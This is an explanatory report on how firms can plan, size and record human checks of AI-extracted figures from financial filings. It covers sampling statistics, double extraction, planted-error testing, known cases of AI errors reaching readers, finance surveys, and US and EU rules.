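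Most figures in financial statements are closer to the simple kind. For example, "What was Services' operating profit in the latest nine months?" has one answer in one cell. For such questions, a short passage or table cell is probably the best evidence to show first, with a link to the full page. In the experiment, checking against retrieved passages took 28% less time than checking against the PDF, with no sign that people caught fewer errors. To check a summary of a company's risks, the reviewer should start with the whole section.

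In *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026), several people who work in drug development said they found it difficult to judge AI summaries without links from each claim to its source passage.

Reviewers still need enough evidence to see the mistake, and the Bank of America quote lacked the column headings that would have shown it. A short excerpt therefore works only if it comes with the full header path or, for a calculated figure, the record of its formula and inputs.

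## Planning a manual check: which answers and how many

A firm choosing or monitoring a system wants to know how often its answers are wrong. A random sample works well for this, since the firm can learn a lot about thousands of answers from a few dozen checks. Sampling is mostly unsuitable for an analyst who wants to correct the wrong figures in a report before publishing it, because every error outside the sample remains. Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, makes a similar distinction between auditing and inspection. Auditors spot-check for signs of trouble, and reducing errors is "emphatically not" their goal, while inspectors who want to remove errors have to go through every formula.

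### Estimating a system's error rate

Let p be the share of answers that are wrong and s the reviewer's detection rate. A check of one randomly chosen answer finds an error with probability p × s, so the chance of finding no error in n checks is:

(1 − p × s)^n

If this chance is 5% or less and the reviewer finds nothing, the firm can be 95% confident that the error rate is below p. The table gives the number of checks this takes. It uses the approximate detection rates calculated earlier, which were 0.74 for people who checked answers against a full PDF and 0.40 for people who checked them against an AI explanation.

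| Error rate to rule out | Perfect reviewer | s = 0.74 | s = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 80 | 149 |
| 2% | 149 | 201 | 373 |
| 1% | 299 | 404 | 748 |

The rule of three is a shortcut for the same calculation. When p is small and the reviewer is perfect, the formula is close to e^(−n × p), which is about 5% when n × p = 3. After n checks that find no errors, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 3/n, or 3% for 100 checks. With an imperfect reviewer, the limit is 3/(n × s), so 100 such checks rule out only rates above 4.1% at s = 0.74, or 7.5% at s = 0.40.

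If the reviewer does find errors, the 3 becomes 4.7 for one error, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. Two errors in 100 checks at s = 0.74 give a best estimate of 2/74, or 2.7%, and an upper limit of 6.3/74, or 8.5%. Someone should confirm each apparent error before counting it, since reviewers sometimes reject correct answers.

The formula assumes that the reviewer picks answers at random. A reviewer learns much less from twenty figures in one table than from twenty figures in twenty filings, because a parser that misplaces one heading can cause errors throughout the table.

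Auditors arrive at nearly the same number of checks. *AS 2315* is the audit sampling standard of the PCAOB, the board that oversees audits of US public companies. In one of its examples, an auditor can tolerate a deviation rate of 5% and checks 60 items. If the auditor finds no deviations, they may conclude that the risk of a rate above 5% is acceptably low. If they find two or more, they may conclude that the risk is too high. This is consistent with the formula, under which a population with a 5% rate would produce no deviations in a sample of 60 only 4.6% of the time, but two or fewer about 42% of the time.

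That example leaves out the detection rate. The PCAOB recognizes, in wording that applies until December 15, 2026, that an auditor can examine every item and still miss a misstatement, but it considers that good planning and supervision can make this risk negligible. The experiments on people checking AI answers give little reason to expect the risk to be negligible for analysts. At a detection rate of s = 0.74, a system with a 5% error rate has a 10% chance of passing a 60-item check with no errors found. At s = 0.40, the chance is 30%.

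### Why a sample leaves most errors in a report

Suppose an analyst's report contains 400 figures, 8 of them wrong, and a reviewer checks 40 at random. The chance that all eight wrong figures fall outside the sample is:

(360/400) × (359/399) × ... × (353/393) = 0.43

The sample contains no wrong figures 43% of the time. If the reviewer catches 74% of the wrong figures in the sample (s = 0.74), the chance of finding no error rises to 54%. On average, the sample contains 0.8 wrong figures and the reviewer catches 0.6, leaving 7.4 in the report.

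A larger sample improves the check only slowly. Even a perfect reviewer would have to check 398 of the 400 figures to have a 95% chance of finding all eight errors.

### Advice to check a fixed share

Gogovi (2026) considers spot-checking a stratified 25% sample (drawn from every type of item) sufficient for most research purposes when a tool extracts data from papers it has retrieved. This advice appears in *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research*, which describes a university course on using AI for literature reviews. The paper gives no calculation or source for the 25%. Its evidence that the course works is mostly students' ratings of their own confidence and skills, which can't show whether a 25% check catches enough errors.

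Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, pooled error rates from published papers and re-evaluated 10% of the papers to test how reliably they had extracted the numbers. They justify the 10% briefly, as "standard for the domain".

If a perfect reviewer checks a share f of the figures, the chance of missing all D wrong ones is roughly (1 − f)^D. For a given share, that chance depends on the number of errors and hardly at all on the length of the report.

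| Figures in the report | Figures in a 25% check | Wrong figures that a clean check can't rule out | As a share of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 9 | 23% |
| 400 | 100 | 10 | 2.5% |
| 4,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.25% |

So even if a 25% check finds no errors, a report of almost any size could still contain about ten wrong figures, and the 400-figure report could contain about 14 if the reviewer's detection rate is 0.74. Ten wrong figures would embarrass most analysts. A fixed share makes even less sense for estimating an error rate, because it gives far too few checks on a short report and far too many on a long one. The PCAOB notes that population size has virtually no effect on the sample size an auditor needs, unless the population is very small.

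### Checking the riskiest figures first

A reviewer who has time to check only some of the figures should start with those most likely to be wrong, which earlier results suggest are calculated figures, units, segment tables and numbers in prose. Suppose that 120 of the 400 figures are of these kinds and contain five of the eight errors. Their error rate is then about four times that of the other figures. This split is invented, but Nandula's results imply a ratio of a little under three for segments and prose, and calculated figures were even more overrepresented among FinGround's known misses.

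| What the reviewer checks, at s = 0.74 | Wrong figures among them | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 at random | 0.8 | 0.6 | 7.4 |
| 40 of the riskier figures | 1.7 | 1.2 | 6.8 |
| 120 at random | 2.4 | 1.8 | 6.2 |
| All 120 riskier figures | 5.0 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| All 400 | 8.0 | 5.9 | 2.1 |

Choosing the 40 figures to check from the riskier ones doubles the number of errors caught and cuts the chance that the sample contains no errors from 43% to 13%, but most of the errors still remain in the report.

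Panko objects to checking only the "riskiest parts" of a spreadsheet. Complex formulas are more likely to be wrong, but there are probably tens of ordinary formulas for each one, so most of the errors may be in ordinary cells. Whether this is true of a financial report depends on how many of its figures are risky. If only 10 of the 400 figures were risky, and they were wrong four times as often as the rest, they would contain less than one of the eight errors on average. With 120 risky figures, they contain most of the errors. The objection is a good reason to check ordinary figures too, but it is still better to start with the risky ones.

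Evidence from other fields also favors targeting. *Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact* (2008) compared random checks of questionnaire data with checks of entries that a program had flagged. For people's ages, random checks found 1 error in 800 entries, and checks of flagged entries found 11 in 416. For number of children, the counts were 9 in 800 and 12 in 223. The program's filter for age at marriage raised many false alarms, and its advantage over random checking was not statistically significant.

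Models also do better on some kinds of items than on others. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* (2026), a case study in health economics, the average share of wrong values was 8.9% for patient characteristics and 25.4% for costs. But patient characteristics had the most missing values, at 17.9%. A reviewer who checked only the values the model returned would have overestimated how well it handled patient characteristics.

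The PCAOB also warns auditors that they can't find omitted items by sampling recorded ones. To find a figure that should be in the report but isn't, the reviewer has to start from the filing and check the report against it.

The choice of which answers to check should depend on their importance as well as their risk of error. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine individually any item for which they can't justify accepting sampling risk, such as one whose misstatement alone could exceed the tolerable amount. In an analyst's report, these items would be the headline figures and the inputs to a valuation or recommendation.

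### Reading beside the source, or extracting again

A reviewer can look at the answer and its source side by side. Or a second person can find the figure in the filing without seeing the answer, and software can compare the two values. Researchers who type data from paper forms call the second procedure double entry and have measured it for decades.

Kawado, Hinotsu and colleagues (2003), in *A comparison of error detection rates*, tested it against reading aloud, in which one person reads out the typed data and another compares it with the form. They used 560 forms from a Japanese registry of kidney transplants, where typists had made 358 known errors in 104,720 fields.

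| Procedure | Errors detected by a different operator | Errors detected by the same operator |
|---|---|---|
| Typing the data again | 88.3% | 69.0% |
| Reading aloud | 59.5% | 39.9% |

Retyping took 74.8 hours and reading aloud took 57.9. Both procedures did about 20 percentage points better when a different person did the checking, so an analyst who checks their own extraction loses much of the benefit.

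Two experiments with students compared double entry with visual checking, which means looking back and forth between paper and screen. In *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking* (Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues, 2011), 38 students checked 680 entries with planted errors. Visual checking left 12.42 errors on average and double entry left 0.47. Reading aloud with a partner left 1.14, but only seven students used it. *Double Entry* (Maxim, Curtis and colleagues, 2015) repeated the comparison with 101 students and found a much smaller gap, with visual checking leaving 2.4 times as many errors as double entry. This time reading aloud with a partner did worst, leaving 4.7 times as many as double entry. Double entry took 45% longer than visual checking.

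Both experiments support entering the data again, but copying a form is easier than extracting a value from a long document. Garza and colleagues found pooled error rates of 0.29% for single entry and 0.14% for double entry, compared with 6.57% for abstracting data from medical records. Finding and interpreting a value seems to cause far more errors than typing it.

For that harder task, a second extraction seems less useful. Saldanha, Smith and colleagues randomly assigned 26 pairs of people to different ways of extracting data from 48 medical studies (*Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy*). When one person extracted the data and the other verified it, 17% of items were wrong or missing, and the work took about 90 minutes per study. When both extracted independently and then settled their differences, the error rate was also 17%, but the work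 took 142 minutes. Giving the verifier links to the exact source passages didn't lower the error rate, which was 18%.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, found in a trial with 100 people that cross-checking two extractions reduced the error rate, measured by study, from 64.7% to 44.9% for drug trials and from 59.9% to 39.5% for trials of other treatments. Each rate was still about two-thirds of the original. Two people can make the same mistake when a document is confusing, and comparing their answers will not expose it.

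Many errors also remain after people check a model's extraction. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared people working alone with people verifying the output of older Claude models, across 9,341 items. After verification, 9.0% of the items were still wrong, compared with 11.0% for people working alone. Missed items were the most common error in both groups. Verifying the model's output saved a median of 41 minutes per study.

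Checking a plain figure in a financial statement is fairly similar to the typing task. Checking a segment figure under merged headings, or a number that an analyst has to calculate, is more like extracting data from a medical study. The measured gain from a second extraction therefore probably overstates the benefit for the figures that most need checking.

Asking a second person to find the value independently also means they must open the filing, whereas someone shown a plausible answer beside a link can approve it without looking. The second person should therefore get the question, the filing and the definition of any calculated measure, but not the answer or the cited page. They should work from the original filing, not from converted text.

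The second extractor can also be another model. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) tested this design by having GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro extract the same 48 fields from each of eight surgical studies. Disagreements between two models are an easy way to choose figures for a person to check, but agreement is weaker evidence that a figure is correct, especially if both models received the same badly converted table.

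### More reviewers and slower reading

Spreadsheet research shows that one careful person can miss many errors. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports an average detection rate of 60% across nine inspection experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total. Detection rates varied widely between errors. In one experiment with 14 errors and experienced spreadsheet developers, fewer than 60% of participants caught even the simplest errors, and three of the errors had detection rates below 10%. Omissions are especially hard to notice. Experience doesn't necessarily help much, since another study found that experienced users inspected faster but caught no more errors.

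A team catches more errors than one person working alone. In an experiment that Panko describes, individuals caught 63% of the errors in a spreadsheet and teams of three caught 83%. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) combined the results of people who had worked alone and found that three of them together would have corrected 81% on average.

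If three people each caught a random 63% of the errors, together they would catch 1 − 0.37³, or 95%. The actual rate is 83% because people tend to overlook the same errors. A third reviewer may be worthwhile for a few headline figures, but multiplying miss rates overstates the benefit.

Speed also affects how many errors reviewers find. Panko cites a study of software inspection in which reviewers found errors in 1.6% of lines when they read 50 lines an hour, and in 0.6% when they read 200. Some of the difference could come from the code itself, but other studies also found fewer errors at higher speeds. The usual advice is to limit an inspection to two hours. Giving a reviewer 400 figures to check in one afternoon in effect means accepting a low detection rate.

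### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

All these calculations depend on a detection rate, and a firm can measure its own by planting errors. Someone changes some figures in a copy of a report, keeps a list of the changes, and counts how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 15 of 20, the estimate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 91%. If they catch 30 of 40, the interval narrows to about 59% to 87%. It is probably best to spread the planted errors over several reports, because a reviewer who comes across 20 in one report will notice something is odd.

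The result depends heavily on which errors the firm plants. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) inserted errors of different severity into scientific papers and tested AI reviewers on them. Almost every system caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones, and the strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtle ones. People will probably show the same pattern, so a firm that plants absurd numbers will overestimate its reviewers. Better errors to plant are last year's figure, a neighboring segment's figure, a three-month figure in place of a nine-month one, or a total that leaves out one input.

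*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), a benchmark of errors in financial documents, describes how to make planted errors realistic. A model generates each error, and GPT-4o judges whether it fits its context. Five experts then make the final selection, remove errors that might create unintended ones elsewhere, and limit the number in each document. A firm doesn't need the full procedure, but it should check whether a planted error creates others, such as a total that no longer adds up.

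Planted errors can also help estimate how many real ones remain. If a reviewer catches 15 of 20 planted errors and finds 6 real ones, there were probably about 8 real errors (6/0.75), so about 2 are left. This works only if the real errors are as easy to catch as the planted ones. The firm must also make sure the altered copy never goes to a client.

### What to record for each check

Panko recommends recording the time spent, the errors found and their severity after every inspection. For figures from filings, the record should also show how the reviewer chose the figure and what procedure they used. Here is one for the Services margin that a misread footnote mark had turned into 2.0%:

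```
Figure      Services operating margin, nine months ended
            September 30, 2025
Answer      2.0%, PDF page 15
Chosen      Calculated figure (all of these checked)
Procedure   Extracted again without seeing the answer
Reviewer    B (did not prepare the report)
Result      Wrong. Correct value 20.1%, PDF pages 14 and 15
Cause       Footnote mark read as part of Services revenue
Severity    High: the text comments on the margin
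Time        4 minutes
Follow-up   Checked every other footnoted figure in the table
```

The "Chosen" line helps prevent a common mistake, which is to mix targeted checks with random ones and so overstate the system's error rate. In the 400-figure example, 4.2% of the riskier figures are wrong, but only 2% of all figures are. A firm should estimate the error rate for each group separately, then weight each rate by the group's share of all figures. Recording the cause of each error is useful because a parser fault or a bad source record has probably made other figures wrong too.

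### A plan for one report

The following plan is for the 400-figure report with eight errors. It rests on these assumptions:

- **Errors:** five are among the 120 riskier figures and three among the other 280. This split is invented.
- **Detection when reading beside the source:** 74%, the full-PDF rate used above, which does not come from analysts.
- **Detection when extracting again:** 80%. This is a guess between that 74% and the 88% for typists in the Japanese study.
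- **Time:** 83 seconds to check a figure with the model's answer in view and 114 seconds without it. These are the averages for two medical researchers in *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* (2025), who were extracting data from reports of clinical trials.
- **Queries:** one check in ten raises a query that takes three minutes to settle, which adds 18 seconds per check. Settling a query never turns a right figure into a wrong one.

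The steps are:

1. A second person extracts all 120 riskier figures again, without seeing the answers (4.4 hours).
2. The same person does this for the 20 most important of the other 280 figures (0.7 hours).
3. A reviewer reads a random 60 of the remaining 260 beside their sources (1.7 hours).
4. If any step finds an error that could affect a whole table, someone checks the rest of that table. The estimates below leave this out.

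| Plan | Hours | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a random 40 beside the source | 1.1 | 0.6 | 7.4 |
| Read the 120 riskier figures beside the source | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| The three steps above | 6.8 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Read all 400 beside the source | 11.2 | 5.9 | 2.1 |
| Extract all 400 again | 14.7 | 6.4 | 1.6 |

Reading the riskier figures removes about one error an hour. After that, each extra hour removes only about a quarter of an error, whether the firm spends it extracting figures again or reading more of the ordinary ones. None of the plans is likely to produce a report free of errors. If reviewers catch each error independently, extracting all 400 figures again still leaves an 83% chance that at least one is wrong.

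Checking the random sample of 60 finds only half an error on average, so it is hard to justify for this report alone. It tests the assumption that the ordinary figures are mostly right. Finding no errors in one report is weak evidence, because the error rate among those figures could still be as high as 6.8%. After ten similar reports with no errors found, that limit falls to about 0.7%, and the firm could reasonably move some of the time spent on the random sample to the riskier figures.

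The estimates depend most on where the errors are. If the eight errors were spread evenly over the 400 figures, the three steps would leave 4.9 of them instead of 3.4. After a few reports, a firm can use its own records to replace the assumed distribution of errors and the detection rates.

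## Errors that reached clients, and who must check

Even a careful check leaves some wrong figures in a long report, so AI errors have presumably reached readers of financial research. But there seems to be no well-documented case of a broker publishing a wrong figure that a language model took from a filing. The few known cases involve a misdated meeting, a product demonstration and invented references.

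### A government meeting in the wrong year

In June 2026 the Chinese broker Founder Securities published a housing market report describing a meeting of the State Council, China's cabinet, on June 7, 2026, that called for new measures to reduce unsold housing and steady the market. A reporter for Economic Information Daily (经济参考报) checked the government's website and found that the passage matched the official account of a meeting on June 7, 2024 (*AI幻觉酿“研报乌龙” 券商投研乱象待治理*, 2026). The State Council held no such meeting on June 7, 2026, and the nearest one, on June 5, did not deal with property.

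Nobody has established the cause. People in the industry told the newspaper that a complete passage with the wrong date looks like a typical AI hallucination. The article also suggests that an AI tool picked up a web page that already had the wrong date, and that the analysts did not check it. But an analyst could make the same mistake without AI by copying from an old note.

If the error was already on the web page, the model may have copied the date correctly. A reviewer who opened that page would have found the 2026 date there and approved it. The reviewer could have caught the error only by checking the government's own record, just as only the original PDF showed the true interest rates in the Gujarat report.

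The Securities Association of China, the brokers' industry body, reported that a few analysts had used wrong and unchecked AI content in public, according to 人民财讯's *中证协报告：禁止分析师直接采信AI生成的未经核验内容* (2026), a news item on the association's report about research in 2025. Brokers generally had no rules for material that analysts got from AI. The association recommended checking AI output and banning the direct use of unverified AI data. The news item includes no count of errors and no examples.

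### Wrong figures in a 2023 demonstration

The clearest public example of wrong company figures is nearly four years old. In February 2023 a Microsoft executive demonstrated Bing's new chatbot by asking for the main points of the clothing company Gap's latest earnings report, then for a comparison with its competitor Lululemon. Fortune (2023) reported that the researcher Dmitri Brereton had found incorrect figures in the answers. A line-by-line comparison in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, includes these errors about Lululemon:

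| Measure | Bing's answer | Lululemon's report |
|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| Operating margin | 20.7% | 19% |
| Diluted earnings per share | $1.65 | $2.00 |

Bing also said that Gap expected sales to grow by a low double-digit percentage, when Gap expected a mid-single-digit fall.

The 58.7% appears nowhere in Lululemon's report, so a simple text search would have caught it. Current models rarely invent figures like this. Claude Opus 5.5's errors in the NumTrace tests were mostly about what a number meant, and those are harder for an outsider to spot in a published report.

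This case is well documented because Microsoft made the demonstration public and anyone could compare it with the companies' reports. A wrong margin in a client note leaves much less evidence, because the broker can correct it quietly and readers will probably take it for a typing error.

### Reports by the large accounting firms

Several of the best-known AI errors in professional work come from firms that audit other companies, although none of these cases is about a filing. Ghani, an accountant writing in a magazine from the professional body ACCA, lists four within a year. Deloitte Australia partly refunded a government department in October 2025 over a report with invented citations, and a similar case followed at Deloitte Canada a month later. EY Canada recalled a report in May 2026 after an investigation found that up to 60% of its references were invented. In June, KPMG withdrew a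 report on AI agents when several organizations objected to its claims about their use of AI. *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026) lists UBS and Britain's National Health Service among them.

Ghani concludes that traditional reviews fail because firms designed them to catch human mistakes. That may be right, but Ghani assumes that someone reviewed these reports and doesn't know what the reviewers did. Anyone could have found one error in the EY report by comparing two passages, without opening a source. The summary valued the whole market for loyalty points at over $200 billion, with 30% to 50% of the points unused, while later pages valued the unused points alone at over $200 billion.

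### Two surveys of finance staff

Because few cases are public, surveys are the main evidence of how common the problem is. Two companies that sell software to help firms control or check their documents published surveys in August and September 2026.

| | Workiva | Macabacus |
|---|---|---|
| Published | August 11, 2026 | September 10, 2026 |
| Who answered | 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals, 847 of them C-level executives | Users of Macabacus software; number not published with the results |
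| Main result | 26% of executives | 62% of respondents |
| What they reported | Internal audits had detected AI errors that reached external audiences or board members | They believed an AI error had reached a client or internal decision-maker in the past year |

The 26% in Workiva's *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026) is the more reliable of the two figures because it refers to errors that an audit found. It would be about 220 people if all the C-level executives answered. But the result doesn't separate errors that reached clients from those that reached board members. The errors were also not necessarily wrong figures, since SecurityBrief Asia's report on the Australian results, where the share was 21%, describes them as "hallucinations or other errors". Companies that never audit their use of AI can't report an audit finding, so the true share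 of companies with such errors could well be higher.

According to FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny*, 84% of the same executives were at least somewhat confident that AI output in annual reports was accurate without human review. Of the 367 institutional investors in the survey, 89% were concerned about the accuracy of AI-generated information in company disclosures, and 47% said they actively looked for errors.

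The Macabacus survey result is much weaker than its headlines suggest. The title of the company's press release, *62% of financial services professionals say an AI-generated error has reached a client* (Macabacus, 2026), mentions clients but omits internal decision-makers. The title of Randall's news report, *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (2026), omits them too and also presents a share of people as a share of firms. If several colleagues at one bank remember the same error, the survey counts each of them.

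Many respondents were also guessing. Randall writes that 46% of the 62% chose "probably, but no one noticed", which would mean that about a third of all respondents reported something firmer than a suspicion. If the 46% is instead a share of everyone who answered, as is more usual for a survey option, the figure is only 16%.

Self-reports like these can show that people in finance know of, or suspect, errors that got past review. They can't give an error rate, because nobody counted the correct answers, and they leave out errors that nobody noticed. The two groups answered different questions, so the difference between 26% and 62% doesn't mean that bankers make more mistakes than executives.

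According to Randall, 85% of respondents to the Macabacus survey take at least half an hour to check AI-made models and documents before a client receives them. At the 83 seconds per figure assumed in the checking plan above, half an hour is enough for about 20 figures.

### When a summary changes the recommendation

An error can also affect a decision even when every figure is right. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*. They used 300 management discussion sections, where managers explain the results in prose, from the 10-Qs of S&P 100 companies, and 297 transcripts of the companies' earnings calls.

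The experiment had three steps:

1. GPT-5.4-mini cut each text to a fixed number of bullet points, about 4% of its original length.
2. Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, read the full text and the summary separately. Each time, they gave probabilities for a bearish, neutral or bullish view of the company, which roughly correspond to sell, hold and buy.
3. The researchers averaged three readings of each version and checked whether the most likely view had changed.

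Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers also had them read the full text again. This gives a baseline for changes in the answers that the summary didn't cause.

| What the model read the second time | View changed: management discussion | View changed: earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The full text again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| A plain summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| A summary written to keep caveats and comparisons | 21.2% | 22.1% |
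| The better-supported of two such summaries, chosen by an AI agent | 19.5% | 19.9% |

A plain summary changed the view for about 95 of the 300 management discussions, while rereading changed it for 21. Longer summaries helped only partly, and in a smaller test with up to 40 bullet points, the view still changed at well above the baseline rate.

Lost context explains some of this. Caveats, comparisons and offsetting facts made up 25% of the facts in the management discussions but only 9% of those in the summaries. When the researchers added the missing context back to summaries that had changed the view, 37% returned to the original view, compared with 16% to 19% when they added the same number of random or boilerplate facts. Most of the changes must therefore have other causes as well. The choice of model is one of them, since summaries by different models led to different views for about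 one document in four.

Asking the summarizer to keep caveats is an easy way to improve summaries of management discussions. On earnings calls, its benefit was not statistically significant, and neither was the extra benefit of having an agent choose between two summaries.

A summary can cite the correct page for every sentence and still lead to a different recommendation than the full filing would. For example, if a summary reports that Services revenue grew 11% but omits that an acquisition contributed to the increase, the page reference is correct, but the growth looks better than it was.

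The experiment has two important limits. Small, inexpensive models made the decisions, and human analysts might react less or more to a missing caveat. The view based on the full text is also not necessarily right. In a separate trial with a commercial forecasting product, Lee and colleagues found that their agent's summaries predicted the ranking of stock returns slightly better than the full disclosures did, while plain summaries did worse than both.

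### Richer reports and less accurate forecasts

FactSet, a financial data company, launched a generative AI tool called Mercury in December 2023. In *Generative AI for Analysts*, Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026) studied real analysts' reports from January 2022 to October 2024, using 46,853 observations, each a report paired with a company it covers. They measured how reports citing FactSet changed after the launch, then subtracted the change in reports that did not cite it. This removes trends that affected all analysts, such as the spread of ChatGPT.

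Reports citing FactSet became richer, with 26% more distinct sources, 24% more topics and 21% more methods of analysis. They were also more likely to come out within three days of an earnings announcement. But the analysts' earnings forecasts became 0.157 standard deviations less accurate relative to those of their peers. If the forecast errors of analysts covering a company have a standard deviation of 10 cents a share, that is about 1.6 cents of extra error.

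The loss was concentrated among analysts who covered many companies, worked in small teams or revised several forecasts on the same day, and was mostly insignificant for the others. The researchers also trained a machine-learning model on the signals in the reports, company data and recent forecasts, and its accuracy did not fall. They conclude that the information was still good but that busy people could not process all of it. This fits the idea that AI makes material easy to collect but someone still has to verify it.

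The study measures forecasts of future earnings, so it doesn't show that analysts published wrong figures. It also tracks citations of FactSet rather than use of Mercury, and an analyst could cite FactSet without using the AI tool, or use ChatGPT and cite another vendor. The share of reports citing FactSet rose from about 25% to nearly 50%, so the later group may differ from the earlier one in ways the researchers could not fully control for. They found no similar change around the launch for reports citing three competing data vendors, which makes a general trend less likely. The tool dates from 2023, and a current one might help busy analysts more, or give them more to read.

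### What US rules require

In the United States, the duty to check falls on the firm that uses the AI. FINRA, which regulates US brokers under SEC oversight, said in Regulatory Notice 24-09 (2024) that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. The two that matter most for research are Rule 2210, which bars false or misleading statements in communications with the public, and Rule 3110, which requires a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance. Neither rule has an exception for mistakes made by a vendor's model.

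FINRA's 2026 oversight report suggests that firms test AI tools before use, keep logs of prompts and outputs, record which version of a model they used, and have people review outputs and regularly check them for errors. The report creates no new legal requirements. FINRA's rules don't cover everyone who reads filings. For example, an analyst at a fund manager usually works under the SEC's rules for investment advisers.

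Auditors of public companies have stricter rules about evidence. The PCAOB's standard AS 1105 requires sufficient and appropriate evidence, where "appropriate" means relevant and reliable. It treats an original document as more reliable than a converted copy, whose reliability depends on the controls over the conversion. Conversion can introduce errors, such as turning 11.00 into 1100. Another standard, AS 1215, requires the audit file to let an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit understand what the team did, what it found, and who performed and reviewed the work.

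An AI answer with a page number would fit these audit standards poorly by itself, but it can lead the auditor to the evidence. Equity analysts don't have to follow the standards, but they are still a useful guide to which records to keep. The source and checking records described earlier contain much of the same information.

### The EU AI Act

Question answering over company filings is not, by itself, a high-risk use under the EU AI Act. The financial uses that the Act lists as high-risk are assessing individual people's creditworthiness and assessing risk or setting prices for their life and health insurance. A system that finds a listed company's operating profit does neither. It could count as high-risk if a bank used it to help decide whether to lend to a person.

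The Act's requirements for these listed uses were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest. A firm that uses AI only to read company filings doesn't need to plan around either date.

A different provision, Article 50, could affect published research. From August 2, 2026, it requires firms to disclose that text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. A free report on the housing market might qualify, but a note for paying clients probably would not. The requirement doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

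### Is it enough that a human reviews the output?

What a firm must check depends on the rule. The exemption in Article 50 requires only human review and editorial responsibility. The Act sets no minimum for how many errors the reviewer must catch, so a firm could probably rely on the exemption without ever measuring its reviewers' accuracy.

FINRA requires brokers to keep the approver's name and the date for approved communications, which a signature provides. But Rule 3120 also requires them to test and verify that their supervisory procedures are reasonably designed. A signature is weak evidence of that, because a reviewer who opens one source in ten leaves the same name and date as one who opens them all, yet catches far fewer errors.

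No FINRA rule sets a minimum error-detection rate for review, so a firm that has never measured its own rate isn't automatically violating a rule. But it would have trouble showing that its review works, especially after an error had reached a client. A small test with planted errors would provide some evidence, as would records of which sources the reviewers opened.

PCAOB standards require an audit supervisor to evaluate whether the team did the work and whether the results support the conclusions. Someone who approves an AI answer without looking at the filing has not made that evaluation, even if the answer is correct.
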